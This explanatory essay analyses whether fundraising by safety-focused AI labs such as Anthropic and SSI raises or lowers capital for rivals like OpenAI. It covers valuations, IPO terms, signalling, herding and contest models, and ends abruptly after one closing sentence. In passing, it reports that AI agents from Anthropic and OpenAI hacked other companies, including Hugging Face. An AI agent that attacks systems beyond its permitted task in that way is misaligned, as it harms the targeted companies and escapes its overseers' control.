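# Do safety-focused AI labs' fundraising claims and valuations draw capital to their rivals?

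## Safety-focused labs, their funding rounds and the claim about rivals

In the spring of 2023 Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company that gives safety as its reason for existing, told possible investors in a pitch deck that the companies training the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". TechCrunch obtained the deck, and AIwire reprinted the sentence in *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown*, along with the terms on offer, $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion.

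A winner-take-all projection is a forecast that one or a few firms will capture most of the value and that latecomers will not catch up. Critics of Anthropic argued that its projection, together with any valuation it helped the company win, may have led investors to fund competitors such as OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left because they doubted it would develop AI safely. An investor who believed the forecast had to own part of a leading lab before it was too late, and Anthropic was only one of the labs raising money. How much the forecast favoured a given rival depends on what "anyone" meant in it. If it meant newcomers, the forecast favoured OpenAI, which already had ChatGPT, but if it meant everybody behind the leader, it favoured only the lab an investor expected to win.

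### What a safety-focused lab is

A safety-focused lab is a company that builds advanced AI and whose founders gave reducing the dangers of AI as a reason for starting it. The definition includes such a company even if it behaves no more carefully than its competitors.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a safety-focused lab. Its founders feared that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to public radio station WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). In its first funding announcement, the company called itself "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2021). Early OpenAI fits the description less well. Ilya Sutskever, later its chief scientist, joined in 2015 because he liked the idea of a nonprofit that would develop artificial general intelligence for public benefit, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe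 Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI turned towards products and revenue, and Sutskever's team reportedly had fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. He left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which makes the strongest stated commitment to safety of the three. It describes "one goal and one product", and promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities and to shield both from short-term commercial pressure. Both Anthropic and SSI began after disagreements within OpenAI, and each departure gave investors another lab to fund.

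Anthropic's case for needing so much money has changed. In 2021 it wanted $124 million for "computationally-intensive research". A year later, when raising $580 million, it cited its own findings that the performance of large language models can change suddenly as they grow, and that safety problems can emerge unpredictably along with new abilities. It argued that studying those problems therefore requires building large models. By the next round Anthropic had a chatbot, Claude, to sell, and it spoke of "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", where "frontier" refers to the most capable models in existence.

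In the argument from scale, "large" means large by the standard of the day, so a lab that accepts the argument will spend more as its competitors spend more. Khaleej Times reports in *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) that Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026.

SSI has also raised billions of dollars, without selling anything. In 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, six times its valuation in September 2024, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks Capital. Its latest funding came on 27 July 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia took a stake that SSI called substantial. Neither company gave an amount, but *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (CNA) attributes the $5 billion figure to one person briefed on the deal. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI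 to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) puts SSI's valuation at $32 billion and quotes the company's statement that its research had become "worth scaling" and that its computing power would grow tenfold within a year. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that SSI has raised $7 billion in total and that investors are pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, though it names no source for the claim about investors.

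People disagree about whether these companies deserve the label. Fortune called Anthropic's commercial success "profoundly ironic", since its founders had left OpenAI partly because they thought it cared too much about commercial products. Sceptics fault Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for quickly building what he says is dangerous. In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had hacked other companies. Anthropic's defenders can point to its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, after which the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". They can also point to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to elect a majority of the board, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, although the founders hold 50.1%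 of the votes on general matters. Amodei said on the first day of trading that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that a stronger financial position only strengthened its resolve.

The dispute matters a good deal for judging Anthropic but much less for where investors put their money, because a rival's backers can act on a forecast of large profits whatever they think of the forecaster's motives.

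### How a private round sets a valuation

A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation is set when it sells new shares. The buyers and the company agree on a price per share, and multiplying that price by the total number of shares, including the new ones, gives the post-money valuation. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation. In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion, so its pre-money valuation was $170 billion and the new investors got about 7% of the company. The $183 billion figure applies the price they paid to the other 93% as well, though nobody had offered to buy those shares at that price.

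Companies label their funding rounds with successive letters, and in each round a lead investor negotiates terms that the other investors accept. The table combines Anthropic's announcements, including the one for Series E, with the valuations and lead investors given in Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The date of Series B comes from SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022), and the month of Series G comes from Fortune (2026).

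| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 28 May 2021 | $124 million | $461 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Series B | 29 April 2022 | $580 million | $3 billion | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Series C | 2023 | $450 million | $4.5 billion | Spark Capital |
| Series D | late 2023 | over $750 million | about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures |
| Series E | early 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
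| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| Series H | 28 May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |
| Stock-market listing | 19 November 2026 | $93.5 billion, plus $26.0 billion placed privately | about $1.5 trillion diluted, $1.1 trillion undiluted | none (Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the banks) |

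Google and Amazon also invested through separate deals. Data Center Dynamics lists $300 million from Google in 2022, $2 billion in 2023 and another $1 billion in January 2025. The valuations of later rounds were public, but Anthropic's announcements of Series A, B and C gave the amount and the lead investor but no valuation, so anyone outside those deals had to learn it from reporters or by word of mouth.

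### Leaks, announcements and listings

A leaked investor deck shows what a company told a few investors in private, but its numbers are only what the company hoped for. Anthropic's 2023 deck sought $300 million, half of it already raised, and the round closed at $450 million. Outsiders also see only what a reporter prints, and they cannot tell how many investors had read the slides before the leak. Reports from unnamed sources need similar care. In November 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but The Rio Times, in *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion*, warned that it could find no written statement from OpenAI. It was also unclear whether the valuation included the new money.

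Information about an announced round is more reliable because the company confirms the amount and names the investors. But the company also chooses the timing and wording of the announcement, and it can withhold details, as Nvidia and SSI did.

A company must disclose far more when it lists its shares. To sell them to the American public, it must file a prospectus, the S-1, with the securities regulator, setting out its accounts and the risks to its business. Anthropic's S-1 included an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. Once trading starts, the market revises the company's value throughout the day. But Anthropic made its first filing confidentially and announced it on its blog, so investors could learn that it intended to list months before they could check any of its figures. Fortune (2026) interpreted the post as a deliberate signal that Anthropic meant to list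 before OpenAI, but warned that a company can withdraw such a filing at any time.

### The terms of the November 2026 listing

Reports of what Anthropic raised range from $81.3 billion to $119.5 billion. They count different things.

Anthropic and its founders first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut* that orders reached nearly seven times the shares available. On 18 November the sellers raised the offer to 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold 956.4 million of those shares and its seven co-founders sold the other 23.6 million. Some accounts give the number sold as 956 million because they leave out the co-founders' shares. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares from Anthropic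 in a private placement at the same price, which brought the total to $107.3 billion.

The underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, also had an over-allotment option, which let them buy 147 million more shares at the offer price. They bought all of them, adding $12.2 billion. At the closing on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported $93.5 billion for the public offering and $119.5 billion including the placement. Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026) follows the same calculation. About $2 billion of the total went to the founders, so Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion before fees, slightly more than in all eight lettered rounds combined.

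The undiluted valuation of $1.1 trillion counts only existing shares. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 14.7% of the company's stock, which implies about 13 billion shares in total, worth just under $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion also counts securities such as stock options and restricted stock, much of which companies use to pay staff. Private post-money valuations usually include promised shares too, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with the $965 billion Series H valuation. The $1.33 trillion in Singh's headline predates the final pricing.

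### The signalling effect and three answers

None of these sums shows by itself that rivals gained anything. The signalling effect is the change in capital reaching rivals that results from what a lab's fundraising leads investors to believe, compared with what those rivals would have raised without it:

signalling effect = capital rivals raised − capital they would have raised had the lab's fundraising left investors' beliefs alone

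The second term is a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if the event had not occurred, and nobody can observe it. OpenAI announced a round of $122 billion in March 2026, a month after Anthropic's Series G. If OpenAI would otherwise have raised $115 billion, the effect of Anthropic's fundraising is $7 billion. If it would have raised $130 billion, the effect is minus $8 billion. The comparison keeps Anthropic in existence and Claude on sale, and removes only the beliefs that the fundraising created. This is because a successful product can draw money to every lab at once, which counts as general enthusiasm for AI rather than an effect of the fundraising.

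Rivals may benefit. The Paypers, in *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*, expected OpenAI's private round and Anthropic's listing to serve as reference points for each other. Khaleej Times suggested that a strong debut could give confidence to other companies waiting to list. Both are journalists' expectations from before Anthropic's shares began trading, and a reference point can lower a price as well as raise it.

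Others think little changes because the money was coming anyway. Armina Rosenberg, a fund manager waiting for an allocation of Anthropic shares, called the listing a useful gauge of investors' appetite for AI, which implies that the appetite already exists. SSI's history lends this view some support. According to JNS, investors backed the company chiefly because of Sutskever, whose reputation did not depend on Anthropic's pitch deck, though other labs' valuations may have influenced the price investors were willing to pay.

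Fundraising by safety-focused labs could instead leave rivals with less capital. Nairametrics describes intense competition for capital among AI companies, and Singh reports that OpenAI had raised less than its original target in the weeks before Anthropic listed. If Anthropic's round used up money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, it crowded out a rival by reducing the supply of cash, which can happen without any change in investors' beliefs. A winner-take-all projection could also hurt rivals by convincing investors that labs that are behind will fail. OpenAI's shortfall is weak evidence for either effect, because the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October and OpenAI had postponed its own listing after its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The effect may also differ between rivals. A high price for Anthropic could help OpenAI, the company most like it,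 attract investors and still leave a smaller lab short of backers.

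## How one lab's fundraising could raise or lower investment in its rivals

When investors pay a high price for shares in Anthropic, other investors may conclude that building advanced AI will be more profitable than they had thought, which makes OpenAI and SSI more attractive too. Or they may expect Anthropic in particular to win, and so find its rivals less attractive. Much of the theory about how one company's fundraising affects its competitors depends on which conclusion investors draw. Fundraising can also reduce the cash available to rivals, because a fund that has spent its money on one lab cannot spend it on another, whatever its managers believe.

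### Why a priced round carries more weight than a slide

The usual starting point is *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which studies employers that can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets the problem up with two groups of workers. A year of education costs each worker c₁ in the first group and c₂ in the second, with c₂ lower than c₁.

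Suppose a year of education costs less productive workers 1 (c₁) and more productive workers 0.5 (c₂), and employers pay an extra 1 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education. That much education costs a more productive worker 0.75, which is less than the extra pay, so they study. It costs a less productive worker 1.5, so they don't. Employers can then tell the groups apart, even if the education taught nobody anything. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

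A weak lab can put a bold claim on a slide as easily as a strong one. Any lab could have written in 2023 that the leaders of 2025/26 would be too far ahead to catch, and no investor could have checked. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) examines whether listed Chinese companies outside finance matched their AI promotion with investment. How heavily a company promoted its AI in reports and presentations did not predict how much it later invested in AI. Even so, heavy promoters' shares beat the market for three to six months after disclosure, then fell behind it. Most of these companies are very different from AI labs, but the pattern suggests that easily made claims can attract money for a while.

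A priced round is harder to fake because someone, mainly the investor, loses money if the price is wrong. In Spence's model, by contrast, workers pay for their own signal. A lab that felt certain its value would multiply would want to sell as few shares as possible, so Anthropic's willingness to sell $65 billion of shares in its Series H round was not in itself a sign of strength. But outsiders did learn that investors with better access to the company's figures were willing to pay the round's price.

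Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, gives reasons to discount funding rounds as evidence of a lab's worth. Investors in private rounds often get preferred shares, which can carry protections that other shares lack, so applying their price to the whole company may overstate its worth. Some investors also sell computing to the labs and profit from those sales, so their investments are weaker evidence than those of a fund with nothing else to gain. Of the $65 billion in Series H, $15 billion was money that large cloud companies had already promised.

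If this kind of signal helps rivals raise money, it should help them most when a round closes at a higher price than investors expected, because a round that closes at the expected price contains little news. If rivals raised just as much extra money after both kinds of round, the cause would more likely be general enthusiasm for AI.

### Following other investors

Investors also watch each other. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed that people who decide one after another may sensibly copy those ahead of them and ignore what they know themselves, which leaves the group worse off. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch) named this an "informational cascade".

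A small example shows how quickly it can start. An opportunity is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor privately receives a signal that is right 70% of the time. The first investor buys if her signal is good. The second sees this and buys if his signal is also good. If his is bad, the two signals cancel out, and we assume he follows his own and stays out. Two purchases therefore mean that both signals were good. The chance of two good signals is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the opportunity is good and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it is bad, so the probability that it is good is now 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

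A third investor with a bad signal can cancel it against one of the two earlier good ones. That leaves her 70% confident that the opportunity is good, so she buys. The fourth investor learns nothing from her purchase, because she would have bought whatever her signal was. He and everyone after him face the same choice with the same evidence. A hundred purchases may therefore carry no more information than the first two, and when the opportunity is bad, a cascade of buying still occurs about 16% of the time.

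The example assumes that every investor pays the same price, but investors in AI labs rarely do. If a good investment returns $100 and a bad one nothing, a seller who had watched the first two purchases would ask for $84. The third investor, who thinks the shares are worth $70, would not buy. Herding should therefore be weak where the price adjusts at once, and Anthropic's price has adjusted a lot between rounds. Herding may be stronger in a rival whose price has not yet adjusted. But money reaches the rival only if investors think the early buyers knew something about AI labs in general. If they think the early buyers knew which lab would win, they will invest in that lab instead.

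Fund managers may also follow the crowd to protect their reputations, one of the motives reviewed in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001). A manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market, but one who alone stayed out of AI has to explain that decision to clients. High prices do not necessarily stop this kind of herding.

The simplest way to check for herding is to compare the dates of the investments. If a rival's backers committed money before Anthropic's round became known, they cannot have been copying Anthropic's investors.

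### Using Anthropic's price to value a rival

Investors often value a private company by finding a comparable, a similar company that already has a price, and applying its ratio of price to revenue to the company they are valuing. For AI labs, they tend to use the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, because the labs grow too fast for last year's revenue to be of much use.

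Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public*. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, attributes the figure to the company's own filing. OpenAI's figure comes only from one person familiar with its October pitch to investors, whose account is repeated in Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*. That person put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion and said the company expected it to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The table applies Anthropic's multiple at different moments to that $50 billion. Peterson gives Anthropic's run rate at the time of Series H as "above $47 billion", and its closing value on the first day of trading comes from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*.

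| Anthropic's price | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple | Implied value of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series H, with revenue at the time | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 | $1,027 billion |
| Series H, with October revenue | $965 billion | $81 billion | 11.9 | $596 billion |
| Listing, at the offer price | $1,500 billion | $81 billion | 18.5 | $926 billion |
| Listing, at the first day's close | $1,750 billion | $81 billion | 21.6 | $1,080 billion |

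The pricing of Anthropic's IPO either raised OpenAI's implied value by $330 billion or lowered it by about $100 billion, depending on which earlier revenue multiple an investor uses for comparison. The value falls if the investor starts from the multiple that buyers actually paid in May, because Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation between May and the listing. It rises if the investor divides May's valuation by October's revenue. Huxiu's *从Anthropic招股书，再看智谱和MiniMax的增长、估值和长期叙事* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between a multiple of 14.4 at the Series H price and 22 at a $1.5 trillion listing. This method exaggerates the increase because the May price was out of date well before the listing. By early October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, prospective buyers already thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion.

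Anthropic became a less steady comparable for OpenAI once its shares began trading. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a low of $73.85 a share on 25 November and a record of $122.18 on 3 December. With share count and run rate unchanged, the OpenAI value implied by Anthropic's share price rose from about $820 billion to $1.36 trillion in those eight days, although the calculation included no new information about OpenAI.

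The revenue figures are an even bigger problem. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* cites a report that OpenAI had sales of $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year. At the offer-price multiple of 18.5, that would make OpenAI worth $741 billion, while the $70 billion it hoped to reach by December would make it worth $1.3 trillion. The two labs also count revenue differently. Anthropic counts the full value of some sales through cloud companies as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Huxiu's breakdown of the prospectus puts Anthropic's sales, marketing and channel costs at 19.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and the cloud companies' cut can be no larger than that. Subtracting the full 19.5% from Anthropic's revenue would raise the multiple to 23 and OpenAI's implied value to $1.15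 trillion.

Investors do not seem to apply the same revenue multiple to every lab. Anthropic's Series G in February 2026 valued it at 27 times its run-rate revenue, and a month later OpenAI's investors paid 35.5 times. Huxiu puts Zhipu and MiniMax, two Hong Kong-listed Chinese labs, at 18.9 and 9.8 times. Investors and a lab may still start bargaining from a similar company's multiple. Huxiu expects Anthropic's listing to lift the two Chinese labs if Anthropic's share price holds and the company keeps growing, and to leave them exposed if the price falls.

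*Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) argues for a cruder process, in which OpenAI's valuation became an anchor, a prominent number from which investors failed to adjust far enough when valuing other AI companies. The paper is largely conceptual and does not estimate what those companies would have been worth otherwise. Anchoring can still be distinguished from the use of multiples, because Anthropic's headline valuation rose by 55% between Series H and the offer price while the revenue multiple that buyers paid fell from 20.5 to 18.5. After that, investors who anchor on the headline valuation should have offered OpenAI more, while those who apply the multiple should have offered less for each dollar of revenue.

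A higher valuation doesn't necessarily bring a rival more capital. To raise $30 billion, OpenAI would have to give new investors 4.8% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $596 billion, but only 3.1% at $926 billion. A rival gets more capital only if the higher valuation leads it to raise more, or if it could not have closed the round at the lower one. Valuing a rival by a multiple of its revenue doesn't work for SSI, which has no revenue.

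### Investors who missed out

Investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as the listing offered, so many got fewer than they asked for. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX, a firm that follows new listings, said some of the demand may simply have come from investors afraid of missing a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Such investors want a stake in a leading lab more than in Anthropic in particular, so they would naturally turn next to a rival with shares to sell.

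The orders overstate unmet demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they want. The original 825 million shares would have cost $64 billion at the top of the price range, so orders for seven times as many would total about $450 billion. Nobody outside the banks can say how much of that exceeds what buyers wanted.

Once trading began, anyone could buy Anthropic shares. The first buyers on the Nasdaq paid $111.50 instead of the $83 offer price, which may have deterred some people, but by 24 November the shares were trading below the offer price. An investor who bought into OpenAI after that was choosing it over Anthropic. So demand from investors who missed out on Anthropic should be strongest after private rounds that turn people away, and it should fade after a listing. It would not explain a rival's new money if that money came mainly from funds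 that already owned Anthropic, because those funds had not missed out.

### Racing for a single prize

The forecast in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck described a race that latecomers would lose. Economists often study races of this kind with a model from Gordon Tullock. Two labs spend x and y in pursuit of a prize worth V, and the first wins with probability x/(x + y). Its expected gain is

V · x/(x + y) − x

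Each lab keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize, which happens when V · y/(x + y)² = 1, where V is the value of the prize, x is the lab's own spending and y is its rival's. If the labs are alike, they spend the same amount, so each spends V/4. If both come to believe that the prize is worth $200 billion instead of $100 billion, each will spend $50 billion instead of $25 billion. In this model, a winner-take-all projection brings rivals more money simply because investors believe it.

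Labs are seldom alike, though. If the prize is worth V₁ to the leader and V₂ to the follower, the leader spends V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)² and the follower spends V₁V₂²/(V₁ + V₂)². When both values are 1, each lab spends 0.25. If the prize becomes worth 4 to the leader alone, perhaps because the leader already has the customers to exploit it, the leader's spending rises to 0.64 and the follower's drops to 0.16. The follower then has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its backers see little point in paying for more. Total spending still rises from 0.50 to 0.80, so the race speeds up even though the follower spends less.

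"Too far ahead for anyone to catch up" is a claim about a head start, which has a slightly different effect. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to both labs, but each of the leader's dollars achieves four times as much as one of the follower's. Both labs now spend 0.16, the follower because its chances are poor and the leader because it is likely to win without spending more.

An investor who believed Anthropic's slide might accept both the large prize, which is a reason to spend more on a rival, and the head start, which is a reason to spend less. With a fourfold handicap, the follower spends 0.16 of what it thinks the prize is worth, compared with 0.25 if it thinks the race is even. The slide therefore increases the follower's spending if it raises the perceived prize by more than about 56%, and reduces that spending if it raises the prize by less. OpenAI's backers in 2023 had ChatGPT and little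 reason to accept any handicap, so the larger prize would have mattered most to them. The same slide could have led the backers of a small lab to give up.

In the model, the runner-up gets nothing, but investors may not believe AI will work that way. Peterson calculated the revenue that would justify the labs' valuations of March and May 2026. With a discount rate of 15% and a cash margin of 25%, OpenAI would need about $1.32 trillion a year within ten years and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. Together that is a little over half of the $5 trillion that he supposes customers might spend on AI software and services in 2036. At valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, the combined requirement rises to $5.37 trillion, which is more than customers would spend. On much more favorable assumptions, a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, the two labs would need only $1.41 trillion,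 well below the $5 trillion. An investor who pays a high price for both labs presumably expects both to succeed, or is buying both because she cannot tell which one will win.

Unlike the other mechanisms, the contest model predicts that a rival's fundraising response depends on how far it is from the leader. If close and distant rivals increased their fundraising in the same proportion after a winner-take-all projection became public, it would be hard to attribute the increase to the race.

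### Crowding out and deterrence

A venture firm has a fixed sum to invest until it raises another fund, and many large investors limit how much they put into one industry. Money invested in Anthropic may therefore be unavailable to its rivals. The listing and the private placement raised $107.3 billion before the underwriters bought their extra shares. If a tenth of that would otherwise have gone to other AI labs, those labs missed out on nearly $11 billion.

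Nobody knows the true fraction, and it may be close to zero. Stock-market investors can sell shares in chip makers or software companies to buy Anthropic's, and most of them could not have bought OpenAI's private shares. The overlap is probably greater in private rounds, where several labs approach the same large funds. A listing also lets early backers and staff sell their shares, and they may eventually put some of that money into other AI companies.

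This kind of loss is separate from the signalling effect, but funding totals combine the two. If Anthropic's fundraising gained a rival $10 billion by making investors more optimistic but lost it $12 billion by leaving them short of cash, the rival's total would show only a net loss of $2 billion, hiding the signalling effect.

Crowding out should be worst in the weeks around a very large round and among the investors who took part in it. Investors who stayed out of Anthropic's round but still turned down a rival must have had another reason. According to two sources in a Reuters report cited by The Paypers, OpenAI hurried to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing. It may have feared crowding out, or it may have expected to look worse once investors could read Anthropic's accounts.

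A large funding round might also stop new labs from starting. In Tullock's contest, a follower spends nothing once the leader has committed as much as the prize is worth to the follower. In the earlier example, the leader values the prize at 4 and the follower values it at 1. If both choose at the same time, the leader spends 0.64 and expects a net gain of 2.56. If the leader can commit first, it can spend 1, keep the follower out and raise its net gain to 3. Shutting the follower out completely is worthwhile for the leader whenever it values the prize at least twice as much as the follower does.

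Contracts commit a leading lab to spending more firmly than cash in the bank does, because the lab can always decide not to spend its cash. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic had at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, roughly 80% of which it either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the computing. The Korea Times put its computing commitments at nearly $900 billion by the time of the listing. Commitments that large may well deter a newcomer from competing directly. But the contracts also leave Anthropic exposed if its customers spend less than it planned, as Peterson points out, and a patient rival might see that as an opportunity.

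If investors kept funding new labs at the same pace after rounds of this size, there would be little reason to think that such rounds deter investment in rivals. SSI has raised billions of dollars without a product, so a new lab can still attract investment, at least if its founder is famous.

| Mechanism | Expected effect on rivals' capital | Rivals it should affect most |
|---|---|---|
| Priced round as a signal | Up if investors learn about AI labs in general, down if they learn about Anthropic alone | Labs with a similar business, above all OpenAI |
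| Herding | Up if investors see the labs as one kind of bet, down if they are picking a winner | Labs that are hard to assess and whose price has not yet risen, such as SSI |
| Comparables | Up or down with the multiple, and only if the rival chooses or needs to raise more at a better price | Labs with revenue that are about to sell shares, such as OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax |
| Missed-investor demand | Up, mostly before a listing | Leading private labs with shares on offer |
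| Contest, larger perceived prize | Up | Labs level with the leader or close behind |
| Contest, decisive head start | Down | Labs far behind |
| Crowding out | Down, mostly for a short time | Labs raising money from the same investors in the same weeks |
| Deterrence | Down | Newcomers that need a great deal of computing |

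## Telling the signal apart from general enthusiasm for AI

OpenAI announced a $122 billion round a month after Anthropic's Series G. The timing is consistent with herding, the use of comparables and demand from investors who missed out, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI's backers not considering Anthropic at all, because general enthusiasm for AI helps both labs raise money. OpenAI's fundraising can also influence Anthropic's, since Anthropic's investors knew OpenAI's new valuation when Anthropic announced its Series H two months later.

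Announcement dates also make the signal harder to identify. Peterson notes that SoftBank agreed on 27 February to invest $30 billion in OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which became $852 billion in March once OpenAI added the new money. The talks must have begun earlier, perhaps before Series G became known.

### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, studied when a researcher who sees members of a group behave alike can tell whether they influence one another. He called the difficulty the reflection problem. In his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he explained the name with the example of an observer who knows nothing about optics and sees a person and a mirror image move together. However long the observer watches, they cannot tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves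 the person or something else moves both.

Manski distinguishes endogenous effects, where people respond to what others in the group do, from correlated effects, where they act alike because they face similar circumstances. Herding among AI investors is an endogenous effect, and general enthusiasm is a correlated one. Both can produce the same amount of investment, so an outsider who sees only the amount cannot tell them apart. Suppose each fund would invest $10 billion regardless of what the others do. The average is then $10 billion. Now suppose each fund would invest only $5 billion on its own, but adds 50 cents for every dollar the average fund invests. The average is again $10 billion, because 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

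### Why a regression misleads

A little algebra shows how large the mistake can be. Let K be the capital that rivals raise, S the strength of the signal from Anthropic's fundraising and E general enthusiasm for AI:

K = bS + cE + u

S = dE + v

The noise terms u and v are independent of each other and of E. The number of interest is b, the extra capital that rivals get from a stronger signal. An analyst who cannot observe E might simply regress K on S, and would get this slope:

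Cov(K, S) / Var(S) = b + cd·Var(E) / (d²·Var(E) + Var(v))

If the signal has no effect, so that b = 0, and c, d and the variances of E and v are all 1, the slope is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The analyst would report that each extra unit of signal brings rivals half a unit of capital, when it brings them none. If Anthropic's fundraising hurt its rivals, with b = −0.3, the slope would still be positive, at 0.2. Data from more funding rounds would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

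Reverse influence produces the same misleading slope even without general enthusiasm for AI. If rivals' rounds (K) influence Anthropic's (S), so that S = K + v, and K and v are independent with variances of 1, the slope of K on S is again 0.5.

An analyst could try to control for enthusiasm, but nobody can measure it exactly. Suppose the analyst adds a stand-in, perhaps Nvidia's share price, that equals E plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The slope on S falls from 0.5 to one third, so most of the bias remains. *Out of Control*, a paper on control variables in accounting research, warns that noise can weaken a control in this way. It also discusses "bad" controls, which make a causal estimate worse. An index of AI companies' share prices could be one. If Anthropic's round lifted the whole index, holding the index fixed would remove part of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

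The slope can still put an upper limit on b. Manski recommends starting with weak assumptions and finding the range of answers they allow. If enthusiasm never reduces either lab's fundraising, and rivals' rounds do not influence Anthropic's, then the second term in the formula cannot be negative and b can be at most 0.5. That rules out a large positive effect, but the effect could still be small and positive, zero or negative.

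### Revenue inside the valuation

Anthropic's valuation also reflects how its business is doing. Between Series F and Series H, its run-rate revenue rose about ninefold, from just above $5 billion, while its valuation rose about fivefold, so the multiple of revenue that investors paid fell from about 37 to about 20. An OpenAI investor who read the Series H announcement learned both what other investors thought Anthropic was worth and how much customers were spending on a product much like OpenAI's. The news about customer spending would have encouraged that investor even without a new funding round.

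*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disputes that these prices depended much on the business. It argues that large cloud companies invest in a lab at a valuation they declare, earn the money back when the lab buys computing from them, and so set a minimum price for the next round regardless of the fundamentals. The falling multiple is hard to reconcile with a valuation that ignored revenue altogether. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because the multiple would also fall if each round started from the last price and adjusted too little for new sales.

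*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) defines "residual exuberance" as the logarithm of an asset's price minus the logarithm of its estimated fundamental value. To exclude the part of Anthropic's valuation that its business explains, one could compare a rival's capital with Anthropic's residual instead of its full valuation. But the residual depends on an estimate of fundamental value, and such estimates vary widely with the analyst's assumptions. The revenue that Peterson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic need to justify their valuations falls by almost three-quarters when he uses more generous financial assumptions. Wang and Chen also warn that a high residual may only mean that the analyst left something valuable out.

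The protections attached to preferred shares also distort the headline price. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Gornall and Strebulaev, which found that headline valuations of venture-backed companies average about 48% above the fair value of their common shares. A lab can therefore announce a higher valuation by offering investors better protections, even if nobody's view of its prospects has changed.

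### Four things to take away

People who disagree about whether Anthropic helped its rivals may be imagining different worlds without it.

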